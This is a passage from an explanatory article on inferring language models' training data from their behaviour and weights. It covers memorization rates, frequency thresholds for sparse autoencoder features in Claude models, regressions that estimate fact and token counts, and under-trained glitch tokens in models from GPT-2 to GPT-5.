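Meta trained both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on Books3. Long enough prompts showed that the larger model had memorized most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a book of essays, while most of the book could not be extracted from the smaller one. As with Pythia, the smaller model's failure to reproduce a passage was a poor predictor of whether the larger model had memorized it.

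A model's average memorization rate is even less informative about individual books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, but nearly all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. It had memorized less than 2% of most of the 200 books tested.

Models of similar size also differed in how much they memorized. At the same threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Larger models generally memorize more, but a smaller model can memorize more of a particular book. If we count only passages that a model would continue correctly at least half the time, Pythia-12B had memorized 0.26% of the novel *Sandman Slim* and Llama 3.1 70B only 0.12%, although both were trained on Books3.

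The high precision in the Pythia table therefore depends on the models sharing the same training data. Carlini and colleagues found an even larger effect of data in Meta's OPT models, whose training text overlapped with the Pile but had been deduplicated and partly replaced. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorized a smaller fraction of the Pile than a 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model. The researchers could not tell whether careful curation or the change in sources was responsible.

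Researchers have also recovered memorized text from production models whose weights are not public. But a memorized passage is weak evidence that a developer trained on a particular book. Microsoft's Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books, could continue the Bible verses and the Obama speech quoted in *We Were Eight Years in Power*, presumably because those passages appear on many websites.

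### Smooth totals and unpredictable passages

Within a family of models that share their training data, the total amount of memorized text is predictable. Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models on a sample with equal representation of rare and heavily repeated sequences. The share memorized rose by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size, and a straight-line fit to the logarithm of model size explained 99.8% of the variation. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) also found that Pythia-12B's average pattern of memorization over the course of training could be predicted from the 410-million-parameter model, but less well from the two smallest models.

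A simple calculation shows how totals can be this regular when individual passages are not. Suppose a million borderline passages each have an even chance of being memorized in a training run, independently of one another. The total will be close to 500,000 every time, with a typical variation of

√(1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 500

or a tenth of a percent. Yet two runs would have only about 250,000 passages in common, half of what each memorized. Real passages are not coin tosses, since a widely copied licence is much more likely to be memorized than an obscure email. But the more borderline passages there are, the less a good forecast of the total says about any one of them.

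Merullo and colleagues' frequency thresholds describe whole relations, so they are closer to the total amount of text a model memorizes than to whether it memorizes a particular passage. If facts behave like memorized text, a small model could help predict what share of star–constellation pairs a frontier model represents linearly, without showing whether the Vega–Lyra pair is one of them. This is only an analogy, because reproducing 32 tokens exactly is a much stricter test than storing a fact that many different sentences express.

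## What developers have reported from inside their own frontier models

Developers of closed models have both the weights and the training corpus, so they could repeat Merullo and colleagues' comparison on their own systems. Anthropic has published a partial equivalent for Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized frontier model in 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found that concepts mentioned more often in text were more likely to have their own features. But they identified these features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which also learn from text, so the frequency effect may come from the SAEs rather than from Claude.

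### Three SAEs on one model

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on activations from a layer halfway through Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, each SAE used fewer than 300 features to reconstruct the activations for a token, and it captured at least 65% of their variation. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were dead, meaning they stayed inactive over 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million live ones.

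To check whether Sonnet had a feature specific to a concept, the researchers gave it a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features that activated most strongly on the last token. Sonnet then described the kind of text that activated each feature, and a person judged whether the description was specifically about the concept.

They measured frequency by searching a stand-in for the SAEs' training text for each name with a space on either side. This overcounts some chemical elements, such as lead, which is also a verb. Elements mentioned often in the text almost always had a feature, while those mentioned rarely or not at all had none. Cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables followed the same pattern. Each of the four categories contained 100 to 200 concepts, and the frequency above which concepts tended to have a feature was similar in all four.

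The threshold here is the frequency at which a concept has an even chance of having its own feature. In all three SAEs, it was slightly below

1 / (number of live features)

| SAE | Live features | Threshold by this rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million features | About 1 million | Once in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million features | About 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million features | About 12 million | Once in 12 million tokens |

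By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live features.

These thresholds are far from the ones Merullo and colleagues found. In OLMo-7B, a relation needed about 1,000 co-occurrences in 2 trillion tokens, or one per 2 billion tokens. If Templeton and colleagues' rule also applied to pairs of names, an SAE would need about 2 billion live features to have one for such a pair, roughly 170 times as many as their largest SAE had. Their study therefore cannot show whether OLMo's threshold holds in Sonnet.

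### A threshold in the instrument

The threshold fell about twelvefold as the SAEs grew, even though Sonnet was the same model in all three runs, so the thresholds in the table cannot be a property of Sonnet alone. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. It may represent the others through combinations of features, just as features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

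Templeton and colleagues also point out that the SAEs' training text was very similar to Sonnet's pretraining data. Anything rare in one was also rare in the other, so they could not tell which one explained a missing feature.

They also suggest that the rule may be connected to Zipf's law, by which the *n*th most common item is about 1/*n* times as frequent as the most common one. If an SAE's features go to the most common concepts first, an SAE with *n* live features would cover concepts down to a frequency of about *c*/*n*, where *c* is the frequency of the most common concept. The threshold would then be inversely proportional to the number of live features, even if the model represented every concept equally well.

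Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that SAEs can favour frequent features even when the activations don't come from a language model. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as features and produced artificial activations by adding about 20 of them at a time. The most common features were active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Each SAE had room for exactly 3,200 features, but three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of them and the fourth recovered 43%. All four recovered mostly the most frequent features.

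When all the features in that test were equally common, the fourth type of SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three still recovered almost none, so frequency was not the only obstacle. Anthropic used a more traditional type of SAE that the test did not include, so these percentages may not apply to Sonnet.

*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found a similar bias in SAEs trained on real language models. The SAEs reproduced a model's activations more accurately for common short phrases than for rare ones. The most common tokens each had their own feature, while less common tokens shared features.

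*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a result that does not fit the simple rule. It used SAEs trained on text that was 74% English, with the rest in German, Spanish, French and Italian. These five languages had fewer language-specific features than the other languages tested. Perhaps many of their features respond to several of the five and so do not count as specific to any one.

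### An experiment to separate the two

Researchers could separate the two explanations by independently changing how often a concept appears in the model's training text and in the SAE's. They could invent some chemical elements, write varied passages about their properties, and add the passages at different rates to the training text of a small open-data model. After training the model, they would fit SAEs using text that mentioned the same elements either rarely or often.

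| Element in the model's training text | Element in the SAE's training text | Result if only the SAE matters | Result if only the model matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Rare | No feature | No feature |
| Rare | Common | Feature | No feature |
| Common | Rare | No feature | Feature |
| Common | Common | Feature | Feature |

If both matter, a feature should appear reliably only when the element is common in both texts.

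Part of this experiment would not require training a new language model. Researchers could train an SAE on OLMo using text that mentions a rare metal, such as rhenium, as often as carbon. If rhenium gained a feature, its earlier absence would have been due to the SAE rather than to OLMo. Anthropic could do the same with Sonnet without revealing its corpus, and OpenAI could do it with GPT-4, on which its researchers have also trained SAEs. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs for concepts that ordinary SAEs miss because the concepts are rare in the pretraining data, though it does so to find those concepts rather than to explain the threshold.

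Each condition would need several SAEs, because the features an SAE learns vary from run to run. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features. A rare element might have a feature in one SAE and not in another, even with the same model and text. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), agreement between separately trained SAEs keeps improving substantially as they train on more activations.

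The experiment would also need a strict test of whether a feature represents an element. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, automatic descriptions of the features were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained models. A random model still gives each token a consistent vector, so an SAE could find a "rhenium" feature in a model that had learned nothing about rhenium. Only the trained models' features became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

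A better test would therefore count a feature only if it also responded to a description of the element that didn't name it. At least some of Sonnet's features would pass. Templeton and colleagues found one for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text. When they raised the feature to ten times its usual maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Findings like these are good evidence that Sonnet represents a concept, but failing to find a feature is much weaker evidence that it does not.

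### Features shared between languages

Anthropic has also compared features across languages, which affects how researchers should count a concept's appearances in training data. If a model uses the same features for Paris in English and Chinese, text in both languages might help form them.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller production model from October 2024. To replace part of the model's computation, they used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, with 30 million features across all layers. They asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They labelled some parts of the computation multilingual, and 20 of the 27 features in those parts were active in all three languages.

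They then tested whether Haiku used these features to answer. They suppressed the antonym features and added synonym features taken from an English prompt. In all three languages, Haiku responded with a synonym of "small" in the language of the question. This worked only once the added features were about four times their usual strength.

For a broader test, they collected paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each layer and each pair of languages, they calculated

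overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either version

If two versions each activate 1,000 features and share 500 of them, the overlap is 500/1,500, or a third. Unrelated paragraphs served as the baseline.

The overlap in features between languages was largest in Haiku's middle layers. Features near the beginning and end were much more specific to one language, probably because the model has to read and write particular words there. Haiku also had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between Chinese and either of the other two languages. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model did.

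This fits Grosse and colleagues' earlier finding that English passages influenced responses to Korean and Turkish requests more in larger models. Together, the results suggest that representations depend less on the language of the training text as models grow. An English proxy corpus could therefore underestimate how much relevant text a frontier model has seen, particularly about a place or person that people write about mainly in another language.

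But a comparison of two models is weak evidence of a trend with size. Their training text may have contained different amounts of French and Chinese, and the transcoder may have worked better on one model than on the other. English also kept a special role in Haiku, where the shared features for largeness often had a stronger direct effect on "large" and "big" than on the equivalent words in other languages.

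Work on open models addresses some of these questions. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained models on different proportions of English and other languages. The models formed shared representations even when no language dominated the training data, so sharing does not require an English-heavy corpus. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated the antonym study on individual neurons in the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Neurons that tracked a word's meaning appeared in the early and middle layers, while those that tracked its language were most common in the final layers. This broadly matches what Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku, but it does not show whether sharing increases with model size.

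### Private data and selected results

Neither Anthropic study gives counts from the model's own pretraining corpus. Templeton and colleagues counted words in a stand-in for the SAEs' training text, and Lindsey and colleagues' overlap test did not involve word counts. Templeton and colleagues also did not disclose Sonnet's size, for safety and competitive reasons, and left the units off some graphs, so even a precise threshold for Sonnet would be hard to use in a formula relating thresholds to model size. They studied a version of Sonnet that Anthropic had already fine-tuned for users, so its features may reflect more than pretraining.

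Outsiders cannot check either study on the original models. They can repeat the methods on open-weight models, as with the antonym study, but a different result there would not show that Anthropic's result was wrong.

Anthropic also decides which results to publish. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method for tracing computations gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from those successes. The overlap test is less vulnerable to this kind of selection because it covers many paragraphs rather than a few chosen prompts.

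Anthropic has since replaced both Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku with more capable models. Repeating the frequency analysis on a newer model would not help much unless the researchers also varied the SAE's training text. If the SAE produces the threshold, the same threshold would probably appear in the newer model and could easily be mistaken for a small-model finding that had transferred.

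## Estimating training frequencies from a model's weights and activations

Outsiders who have a model's weights but not its corpus must use the model's internals to estimate how often a term such as "Paris" appeared in the training data. Merullo and colleagues had found that frequent facts tend to have good linear maps, so they tried to estimate a fact's frequency from the quality of its map.

### A regression from linear maps to counts

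They used a random forest, which averaged the predictions of 100 decision trees. Each tree sorts examples with a series of yes-or-no tests on their measurements. Two measurements, the log probability of the correct answer and the accuracy over five trials, came from the model's ordinary answers. The other four described the linear map: its faithfulness score, its causality score, the log probability it gave to the correct answer, and a stricter causality score that counts an edit only if the intended answer becomes the model's most probable answer.

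The forest used these numbers to predict either how often the object of a fact (such as The Beatles in "John Lennon was a member of The Beatles") appeared in the corpus, or how often the subject and object appeared together. Objects within a relation tend to have similar counts, so the researchers tested the forest on each relation after training it only on the others.

A prediction counted as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count. This is a generous test, since a prediction of 10,000 would be correct for any true count from 1,000 to 100,000. Within OLMo-7B, about 70% of the predictions for objects were correct. A forest given only the log probabilities and accuracies did about 30 percentage points worse, which was little better than guessing. The average error was a factor of about 8 with the linear maps (2.1 on a natural-log scale) and about 67 without them (4.2). The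 strict causality score was the most useful measurement, and scrambling it lowered the forest's accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

Merullo and colleagues then fitted a random forest on one model and tested it on another, treating the second model's training corpus as unknown. The table gives the share of predictions within a factor of ten of the true frequency.

| Count to predict | Fitted on | Tested on | With linear-map scores | Log probabilities only | Always guessing the mean |
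|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | OLMo-7B | GPT-J | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Object | GPT-J | OLMo-7B | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Subject and object together | OLMo-7B | GPT-J | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Subject and object together | GPT-J | OLMo-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The first row is the encouraging result because the forest did twice as well as guessing the mean on a model and corpus it wasn't trained on. In the other direction, the gain was only eight percentage points, less than the reported spread in the results (±0.12 for the forest and ±0.17 for the mean).

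The scores in the last two rows are higher but less impressive. Most pairs have similar counts, so guessing the mean already does well, and the researchers consider the forest barely better than that. This matters because the frequency thresholds are stated in co-occurrences. The strong correlation between causality and co-occurrence was for averages over whole relations, whereas the forest has to predict the count for a single pair.

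### From Australia to Boötes

Some individual predictions show how far the method can miss. All of these come from a forest fitted on OLMo and tested on GPT-J.

| Fact | True count of the object | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menangle Park is in Australia | 3,582,602 | 2,986,989 | 1.2 times too low |
| People in Brazil speak Portuguese | 561,005 | 845,406 | 1.5 times too high |
| Prince William's mother is Princess Diana | 27,094 | 5,826 | Nearly 5 times too low |
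| Prince Harry's mother is Princess Diana | 27,094 | 131 | 207 times too low |
| Arcturus is in Boötes | 2,817 | 974,550 | 346 times too high |

The two princes have the same mother, so the true count is the same for both, yet one prediction is 44 times the other. Averaging over many subjects might reduce this kind of error for Australia, which has many landmarks, but Princess Diana had only two sons to average over.

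Merullo and colleagues suggest that the forest's estimates may be poor for constellations because they are rare, and good for relations involving countries because it had learned from similar relations. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, since the forest predicted 59 mentions of Caroline Bright, the mother of the actor Will Smith, close to the true count of 48. But someone investigating an undisclosed corpus couldn't tell whether the estimate for a rare name was close, as it was for Caroline Bright, or far off, as it was for Boötes.

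### How model size would bias the estimates

Merullo and colleagues present the regression as a way to study open-weight models whose training data is undisclosed. They tested it on two models with known corpora and six to seven billion parameters each, and say they can't guarantee that it works beyond those settings. Nobody appears to have published a test on a larger model.

Size could bias it badly. Suppose that a map's causality depends on how a pair's count *n* compares with the model's threshold *T*, so that a pair at the threshold gets the same score in every model. A forest fitted on one model and used on another would then give

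estimate = *n* × *T*(fitted model) / *T*(tested model)

OLMo-7B's threshold is about 1,000 co-occurrences. If a much larger model needs only a tenth as many, a pair that appears 100 times in its training data will have the same score as a pair that appears 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's. The forest will then estimate 1,000 for that pair, and all its estimates for the larger model will be ten times too high.

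The measured thresholds imply the same error on a smaller scale. A forest fitted on OLMo-1B would overstate OLMo-7B's counts about fourfold, and one fitted on OLMo-7B would understate GPT-J's by about half. Both errors fall within the factor of ten that the test allows, so good results on it do not rule out a bias from model size.

Differences in corpus size could add a second error. When the researchers applied the forest to another model, they scaled its estimates by the ratio of the two models' training tokens. That makes sense if a linear map depends on a fact's share of the text, but their checkpoints suggest that it depends on the raw count. If so, for a model trained on 20 trillion tokens instead of OLMo's 2 trillion, the scaling would turn the estimate of 1,000 into 10,000 for a pair that appeared 100 times in its training data.

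A constant error would not change the ranking of facts, and one known count in the larger model would be enough to correct it. The upper limit on the scores is a worse problem. Causality cannot exceed 1, so in a model with a threshold of 100, a pair seen 10,000 times and a pair seen a million times would both score close to the maximum. The forest could tell only rare facts apart, and its largest published errors include one for a rare constellation. A random forest also predicts by averaging the counts in its training examples, so before any scaling it cannot predict a count higher than the highest of those.

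### Token frequencies in models up to 405 billion parameters

Token frequencies are easier to find in the weights than the frequencies of facts, and here the evidence does reach large models. The last step of a language model multiplies its final vector *y* by an output matrix *W*, which has one row for each vocabulary entry. The result is a score for every possible next token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, looked for a single vector *d* such that

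softmax(*Wd*) ≈ *p*

where *p* lists how often each token occurs in the training text. A model whose final vector was *d* would ignore the prompt and predict tokens by their overall frequency. The researchers found a vector that fitted well in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models, from 0.4 billion to 405 billion parameters.

In the Pythia models, the fit improved about tenfold within a few hundred training steps, at nearly the same rate in every size from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) had also reported that models learn token frequencies very early. So this small-model finding about frequency seems to hold, at least in its general form, well above 70 billion parameters.

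The method needs the frequencies to begin with, though, so it doesn't solve the inverse problem. The researchers use least squares to find the vector *d* that brings *Wd* closest to the logarithms of the token counts. They took the counts for every model from a version of the Pile without copyrighted material. Only Pythia was trained on the Pile, so for Llama, Qwen and Gemma the counts are a proxy for the training frequencies. Even for Pythia, they counted a sample of only about three million tokens. They also left out the rarest 30% of each vocabulary, where an estimate would be most useful. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) likewise uses word frequencies from a public collection, RedPajama, to analyse Qwen, Llama and Mistral models.

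The fit might still reveal where a secret corpus differs from a public one. If a token's fitted frequency is much higher than its frequency in the Pile, the token may be more common in the developer's corpus. Researchers could test this on OLMo by fitting *d* with counts from the Pile and checking whether the fitted frequencies differ from the Pile's in the same direction as the true frequencies in Dolma.

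Simpler measurements of the output matrix are less reliable. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found that in an early checkpoint of OLMo-1B, the length of a token's output vector rose with the token's frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell, so one length can correspond to two frequencies.

Activations also contain information about token frequency. In eight models of up to nine billion parameters, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) predicted token frequency from the full activation vector, accounting for 92% to 94% of the variation. The paper measured frequency in a sample of five million tokens, not in the models' training corpora. Part of the accuracy may come from identifying the token, since a predictor that can identify the vector for "the" can learn that "the" is common.

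None of this measures how often a fact appears in the training data. A village's name may be extremely rare even if the four tokens that make it up are all common, and the count for "Paris" doesn't show how often the text mentions France nearby.

### What the spectrum can say about a corpus

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, tried to read the contents of a corpus from the output matrix without using any counts. The method, singular value decomposition, rewrites the matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

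*W* = *s*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *s*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each *u* gives every token a score, and each *s*, called a singular value, is the strength of that pattern. The spectrum lists these strengths in descending order. Miyashita examined the 20 highest-scoring tokens in each of the 30 strongest patterns of three open-weight models.

In gpt-oss-120b, the strongest pattern consisted of punctuation and words such as "and" and "the", and weaker ones included software terms. Several of Qwen2.5-1.5B's patterns consisted of Korean characters. In Gemma 2 2B, the strongest pattern contained English words with the long s that printers used before the nineteenth century, which makes "myself" look like "myfelf". Miyashita concludes that Gemma's training text included many digitised historical documents. The strongest pattern was 5.9 times as strong as the second in Qwen, 3.8 times in Gemma and 1.9 times in gpt-oss.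 Miyashita attributes these differences to different approaches to choosing training data.

Only the three developers can check these conclusions against token counts from the training data. The only outside check is that a score based on the decomposition flagged a gpt-oss token that users already knew caused odd output. But the score flagged 9,819 tokens, nearly 5% of the vocabulary, so one known case among them is weak evidence.

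The old spellings could stand out because they were rare in Gemma's training data, which is the opposite of what Miyashita concludes. Liu, Arora and colleagues found that the main directions of the output matrix sort tokens from rare to common. Miyashita's program lists only the tokens at the positive end of each pattern, but which end is positive is arbitrary in a singular value decomposition, because reversing the signs of both *u* and *v* leaves *W* unchanged. The commas in gpt-oss might therefore come from the common end of much the same scale, and the old spellings in Gemma from the rare end. Applying the method to OLMo or Pythia and counting the listed tokens in the training corpus would help decide between these explanations.

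The general shape of a spectrum is also poor evidence about a particular corpus. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) argues that uneven token frequencies, which every large collection of ordinary text has, are enough to produce a few very large singular values and a long tail of small ones.

Post-training may also change the matrix. Miyashita found that Gemma's patterns were almost the same before and after post-training, but several of Qwen's changed considerably. OpenAI has released only the post-trained version of gpt-oss, so outsiders can't make that comparison for it.

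### Finding substitutes for the training text

Another approach looks for the text itself. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, start with two copies of a model, one from before fine-tuning (θ₀) and one from after (θ₁). The difference between them shows which way training moved the weights. For each document *x* in a public collection, the researchers estimate *g*(*x*), the change that training on *x* would make. They then look for a set of documents that maximises

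Σ *g*(*x*) · (θ₁ − θ₀)

so that the documents together push the weights in the direction the real data did. Choosing the best documents one by one would produce many near-duplicates, so the method, called SELECT, takes account of those it has already picked. To save computing, it considers only the last layer of the network.

The researchers fine-tuned the test models themselves, on 10,000 examples each, so they could compare the chosen documents with the real data. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) to sort news stories into four topics. A model trained on 1,000 documents that SELECT chose from Wikipedia passages sorted 80% of stories correctly, compared with 66% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the real data. In a test of general text prediction with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, SELECT reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error,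 from 3.3 to 2.3, close to the 2.0 achieved with the real data.

The chosen documents worked well as substitutes, but in the Llama tests they were hardly more like the real data than random documents were. Their distance from the real data was 1.329, compared with 1.331 for random selection, and about 85% of the vocabulary overlapped either way. For the one-billion-parameter Llama model, picking the text that was most predictable to the model did almost as well as SELECT (a perplexity of 2.63 compared with 2.61). Documents can therefore teach a model much the same skill without having the real data's word frequencies, which a test of Merullo and colleagues' findings would need.

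SELECT also can't be applied directly to pretraining. The "before" copy would be the random starting weights, which developers seldom publish, and the method would have to account for trillions of tokens instead of 10,000 examples. It is better suited to post-training data when a developer has released the weights from both before and after post-training. Arcee released both for its 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large, but the largest model Morris and colleagues tested had three billion parameters.

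### Closed models

Outsiders cannot use most of these methods on closed models, because they cannot read or edit the activations. The only version of the regression they could still use is the random forest based on the model's answers, and it needs the probability of the correct answer, which an interface may not return. In the cross-model tests, that forest got 42% of GPT-J's object counts right, compared with 31% for guessing the mean, and on OLMo it did no better than guessing the mean.

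The fit to token frequencies is a partial exception because, in principle, it can be done without the output matrix. Every list of scores that a model produces is a combination of the matrix's columns. If an interface returned the log probability of every token, outsiders could send at least as many varied prompts as the final vector has dimensions, usually a few thousand, and subtract each list's average from its entries. The resulting lists would span the same space as the columns of the centred matrix, so the least-squares fit would be the same. But closed models return at most partial probabilities, and outsiders would still need token counts from a proxy corpus.

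A closed model's ordinary answers may also show less of its token frequencies as models grow. Liu, Arora and colleagues split the final vector into a multiple λ of *d* and a remainder that depends on the context. The probability of a token *w* is then proportional to

*p*(*w*)^λ × *L*(*w*)

where *p*(*w*) is the token's overall frequency and *L*(*w*) is the contribution of the context. When λ is 1, common tokens get the full benefit of their frequency, and when it is 0, they get none. On passages from Wikipedia, λ fell as the models read more of the passage, and it generally settled at a lower value in larger models. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it dropped below zero, so the model was holding common tokens back. The weights of a large model can thus record token frequencies clearly while its answers in a long conversation show little of them. λ stays higher after vague prompts,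 such as "In this world, we can find the", so prompts of that kind would give outsiders their best chance of seeing the frequencies.

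## Under-trained tokens and tokenizers as traces of training data

Many developers of closed models publish the tokenizer so that customers can work out what a request will cost. A tokenizer's vocabulary comes from its own text collection, usually smaller than the model's training data. A string that is common in the tokenizer's collection but rare in the training data gets a vocabulary entry, but the model hardly learns what the entry stands for. Such an entry is called an under-trained token, or a glitch token if it causes odd output.

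### How a string becomes a token

Suppose the tokenizer's text contains "the" six times, "then" three times, "hen" twice and nothing else. Byte pair encoding merges the most frequent adjacent pair at each step:

| Step | Pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 11 | he |
| 2 | t + he | 9 | the |
| 3 | the + n | 3 | then |
| 4 | he + n | 2 | hen |

The order of the merges shows which strings were common. After step 4, all three words are single tokens, so "he" no longer occurs as a separate token in the text, but it stays in the vocabulary. A model trained on this text would never receive it as input. GPT-2's vocabulary has a similar leftover, " TheNitrome", which is a fragment of the username " TheNitromeFan".

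Other under-trained tokens come from a mismatch between the two text collections. The most famous is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with its own entry in the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found it among a group of tokens that had embeddings unusually close to the average embedding and produced strange answers when used in prompts.

The number of such tokens found depends on the test. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, searched three vocabularies totalling 182,517 entries. They asked seven models, including GPT-4, to repeat tokens, spell them and count their characters. They labelled 7,895 entries, about 4%, as glitch tokens. But failing any one of the three tasks was enough for the label, and models of that time often miscounted the letters in ordinary words, so the total probably includes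 many well-trained tokens.

### Finding under-trained tokens in the weights

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used a narrower test that starts from the weights. Their first indicator is the length of a token's input embedding. In most models, training adjusts this vector only when the token appears in the text, apart from weight decay, which shrinks it slightly at every step. After *n* steps, a token that never appears has the embedding

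*e*ₙ = (1 − *d*)ⁿ *e*₀

where *e*₀ is the random starting vector and *d* is the rate of decay. If *d* were 0.0001, less than 1% of the original length would remain after 50,000 steps.

Some models use one matrix for both input and output, and these need a different indicator. At every step, training lowers the scores of tokens that did not come next, so the vectors of tokens that never come next all drift the same way. Land and Bartolo average the vectors of entries they know to be unused, such as placeholders, and compare each token's vector *e* with that average *u*:

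distance = 1 − (*e* · *u*) / (|*e*| |*u*|)

A distance near zero suggests that the token is unused too. The researchers then prompt the model to repeat the tokens in the most suspicious 2% of its vocabulary, and confirm a token as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

OLMo made it possible to check the indicators against real token counts. In version 1.7 of the seven-billion-parameter model, every indicator correlated strongly with how often a token appeared in the first pass through the training text. The relationship held for common tokens as well as rare ones. When the prompt test was run on the whole vocabulary, the most suspicious 2% of tokens included over 90% of those that failed.

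In most models, the confirmed tokens made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary:

| Model | Source of the vocabulary | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | OpenAI, for GPT-2 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J | OpenAI, for GPT-2 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Pythia (6.9 billion) | The Pile | 14 | 0.03% |
| OLMo 1.7 (7 billion) | The Pile | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion) | OpenAI, extended by Meta | 462 | 0.36% |
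| Qwen1.5 (32 billion) | OpenAI, extended by Alibaba | 2,450 | 1.6% |

Pythia and OLMo use nearly the same vocabulary, which EleutherAI built from the Pile. Pythia was also trained on the Pile, while OLMo was trained on Dolma and has about 13 times as many under-trained tokens. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text, has three times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-2 XL. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" tests as under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

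The number of under-trained tokens does not change consistently with model size. It fell from 556 to 462 between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, but rose from 20 to 32 between the 7-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 2. Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in every model they tested, up to 104 billion parameters, so the finding that small models have such tokens also holds for larger ones. The number of these tokens depends less on model size than on how closely the tokenizer's training text matches the model's.

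Miyashita attributed the old spellings in Gemma 2 to historical documents. Land and Bartolo found that many tokens containing the long s were under-trained in the first generation of Gemma. If Gemma 2 is similar, such spellings may have been common only in the text used to train the tokenizer.

However, the embedding-length indicator depends on the training settings. Ai2 applied no weight decay to the first version of OLMo, so the embeddings of unused tokens did not shrink, and Land and Bartolo would have had to use the output vectors instead.

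### Asking closed models to repeat a string

Researchers who lack a closed model's weights can ask the model to repeat a suspicious string and see whether it fails. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models from before GPT-4o failed on many tokens that were under-trained in open-weight models with the same vocabulary. For Claude 2, they picked long tokens that sit inside even longer ones, such as "BFrontend" in "DVBFrontend", because merging into the longer token often leaves the shorter one unused. Some of these tokens caused problems for Claude 2.1, but none affected the Claude 3 models, for which Anthropic had changed the tokenizer. GPT-4o, which also has a new vocabulary, failed on different tokens, including phrases that seem to come from Chinese advertisements.

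A failure is thus good evidence about which vocabulary a closed model uses, but weaker evidence about its training text, because the string could have been absent from that text or too rare for the model to learn.

### Spam phrases in gpt-oss and GPT-5

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss gave outsiders embeddings for nearly the same vocabulary that GPT-5 uses. About 936 entries in gpt-oss have embeddings with a length of around 2, while the longest are over 240. The short ones belong to reserved placeholders, one odd byte sequence, and a few single bytes that valid text seldom or never produces as separate tokens. Nearly all the remaining entries look trained by the first of Land and Bartolo's indicators.

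The longest embeddings include those of common English tokens such as "The" (233) and " code" (244). Those of Abkhaz words and Chinese phrases from gambling and pornographic websites are nearly as long, at around 200. These phrases seem unlikely to be common in the filtered corpus that OpenAI describes.

GPT-5 has trouble with some of these tokens. When a user asked it in 2025 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a word in Malayalam, an Indian language. In a larger test that September, five models received 50 of the Chinese phrases with the longest embeddings, four times each, and had to translate each phrase and name its language. The published results cover 49 phrases:

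| Model | Phrases correct all four times |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4 |
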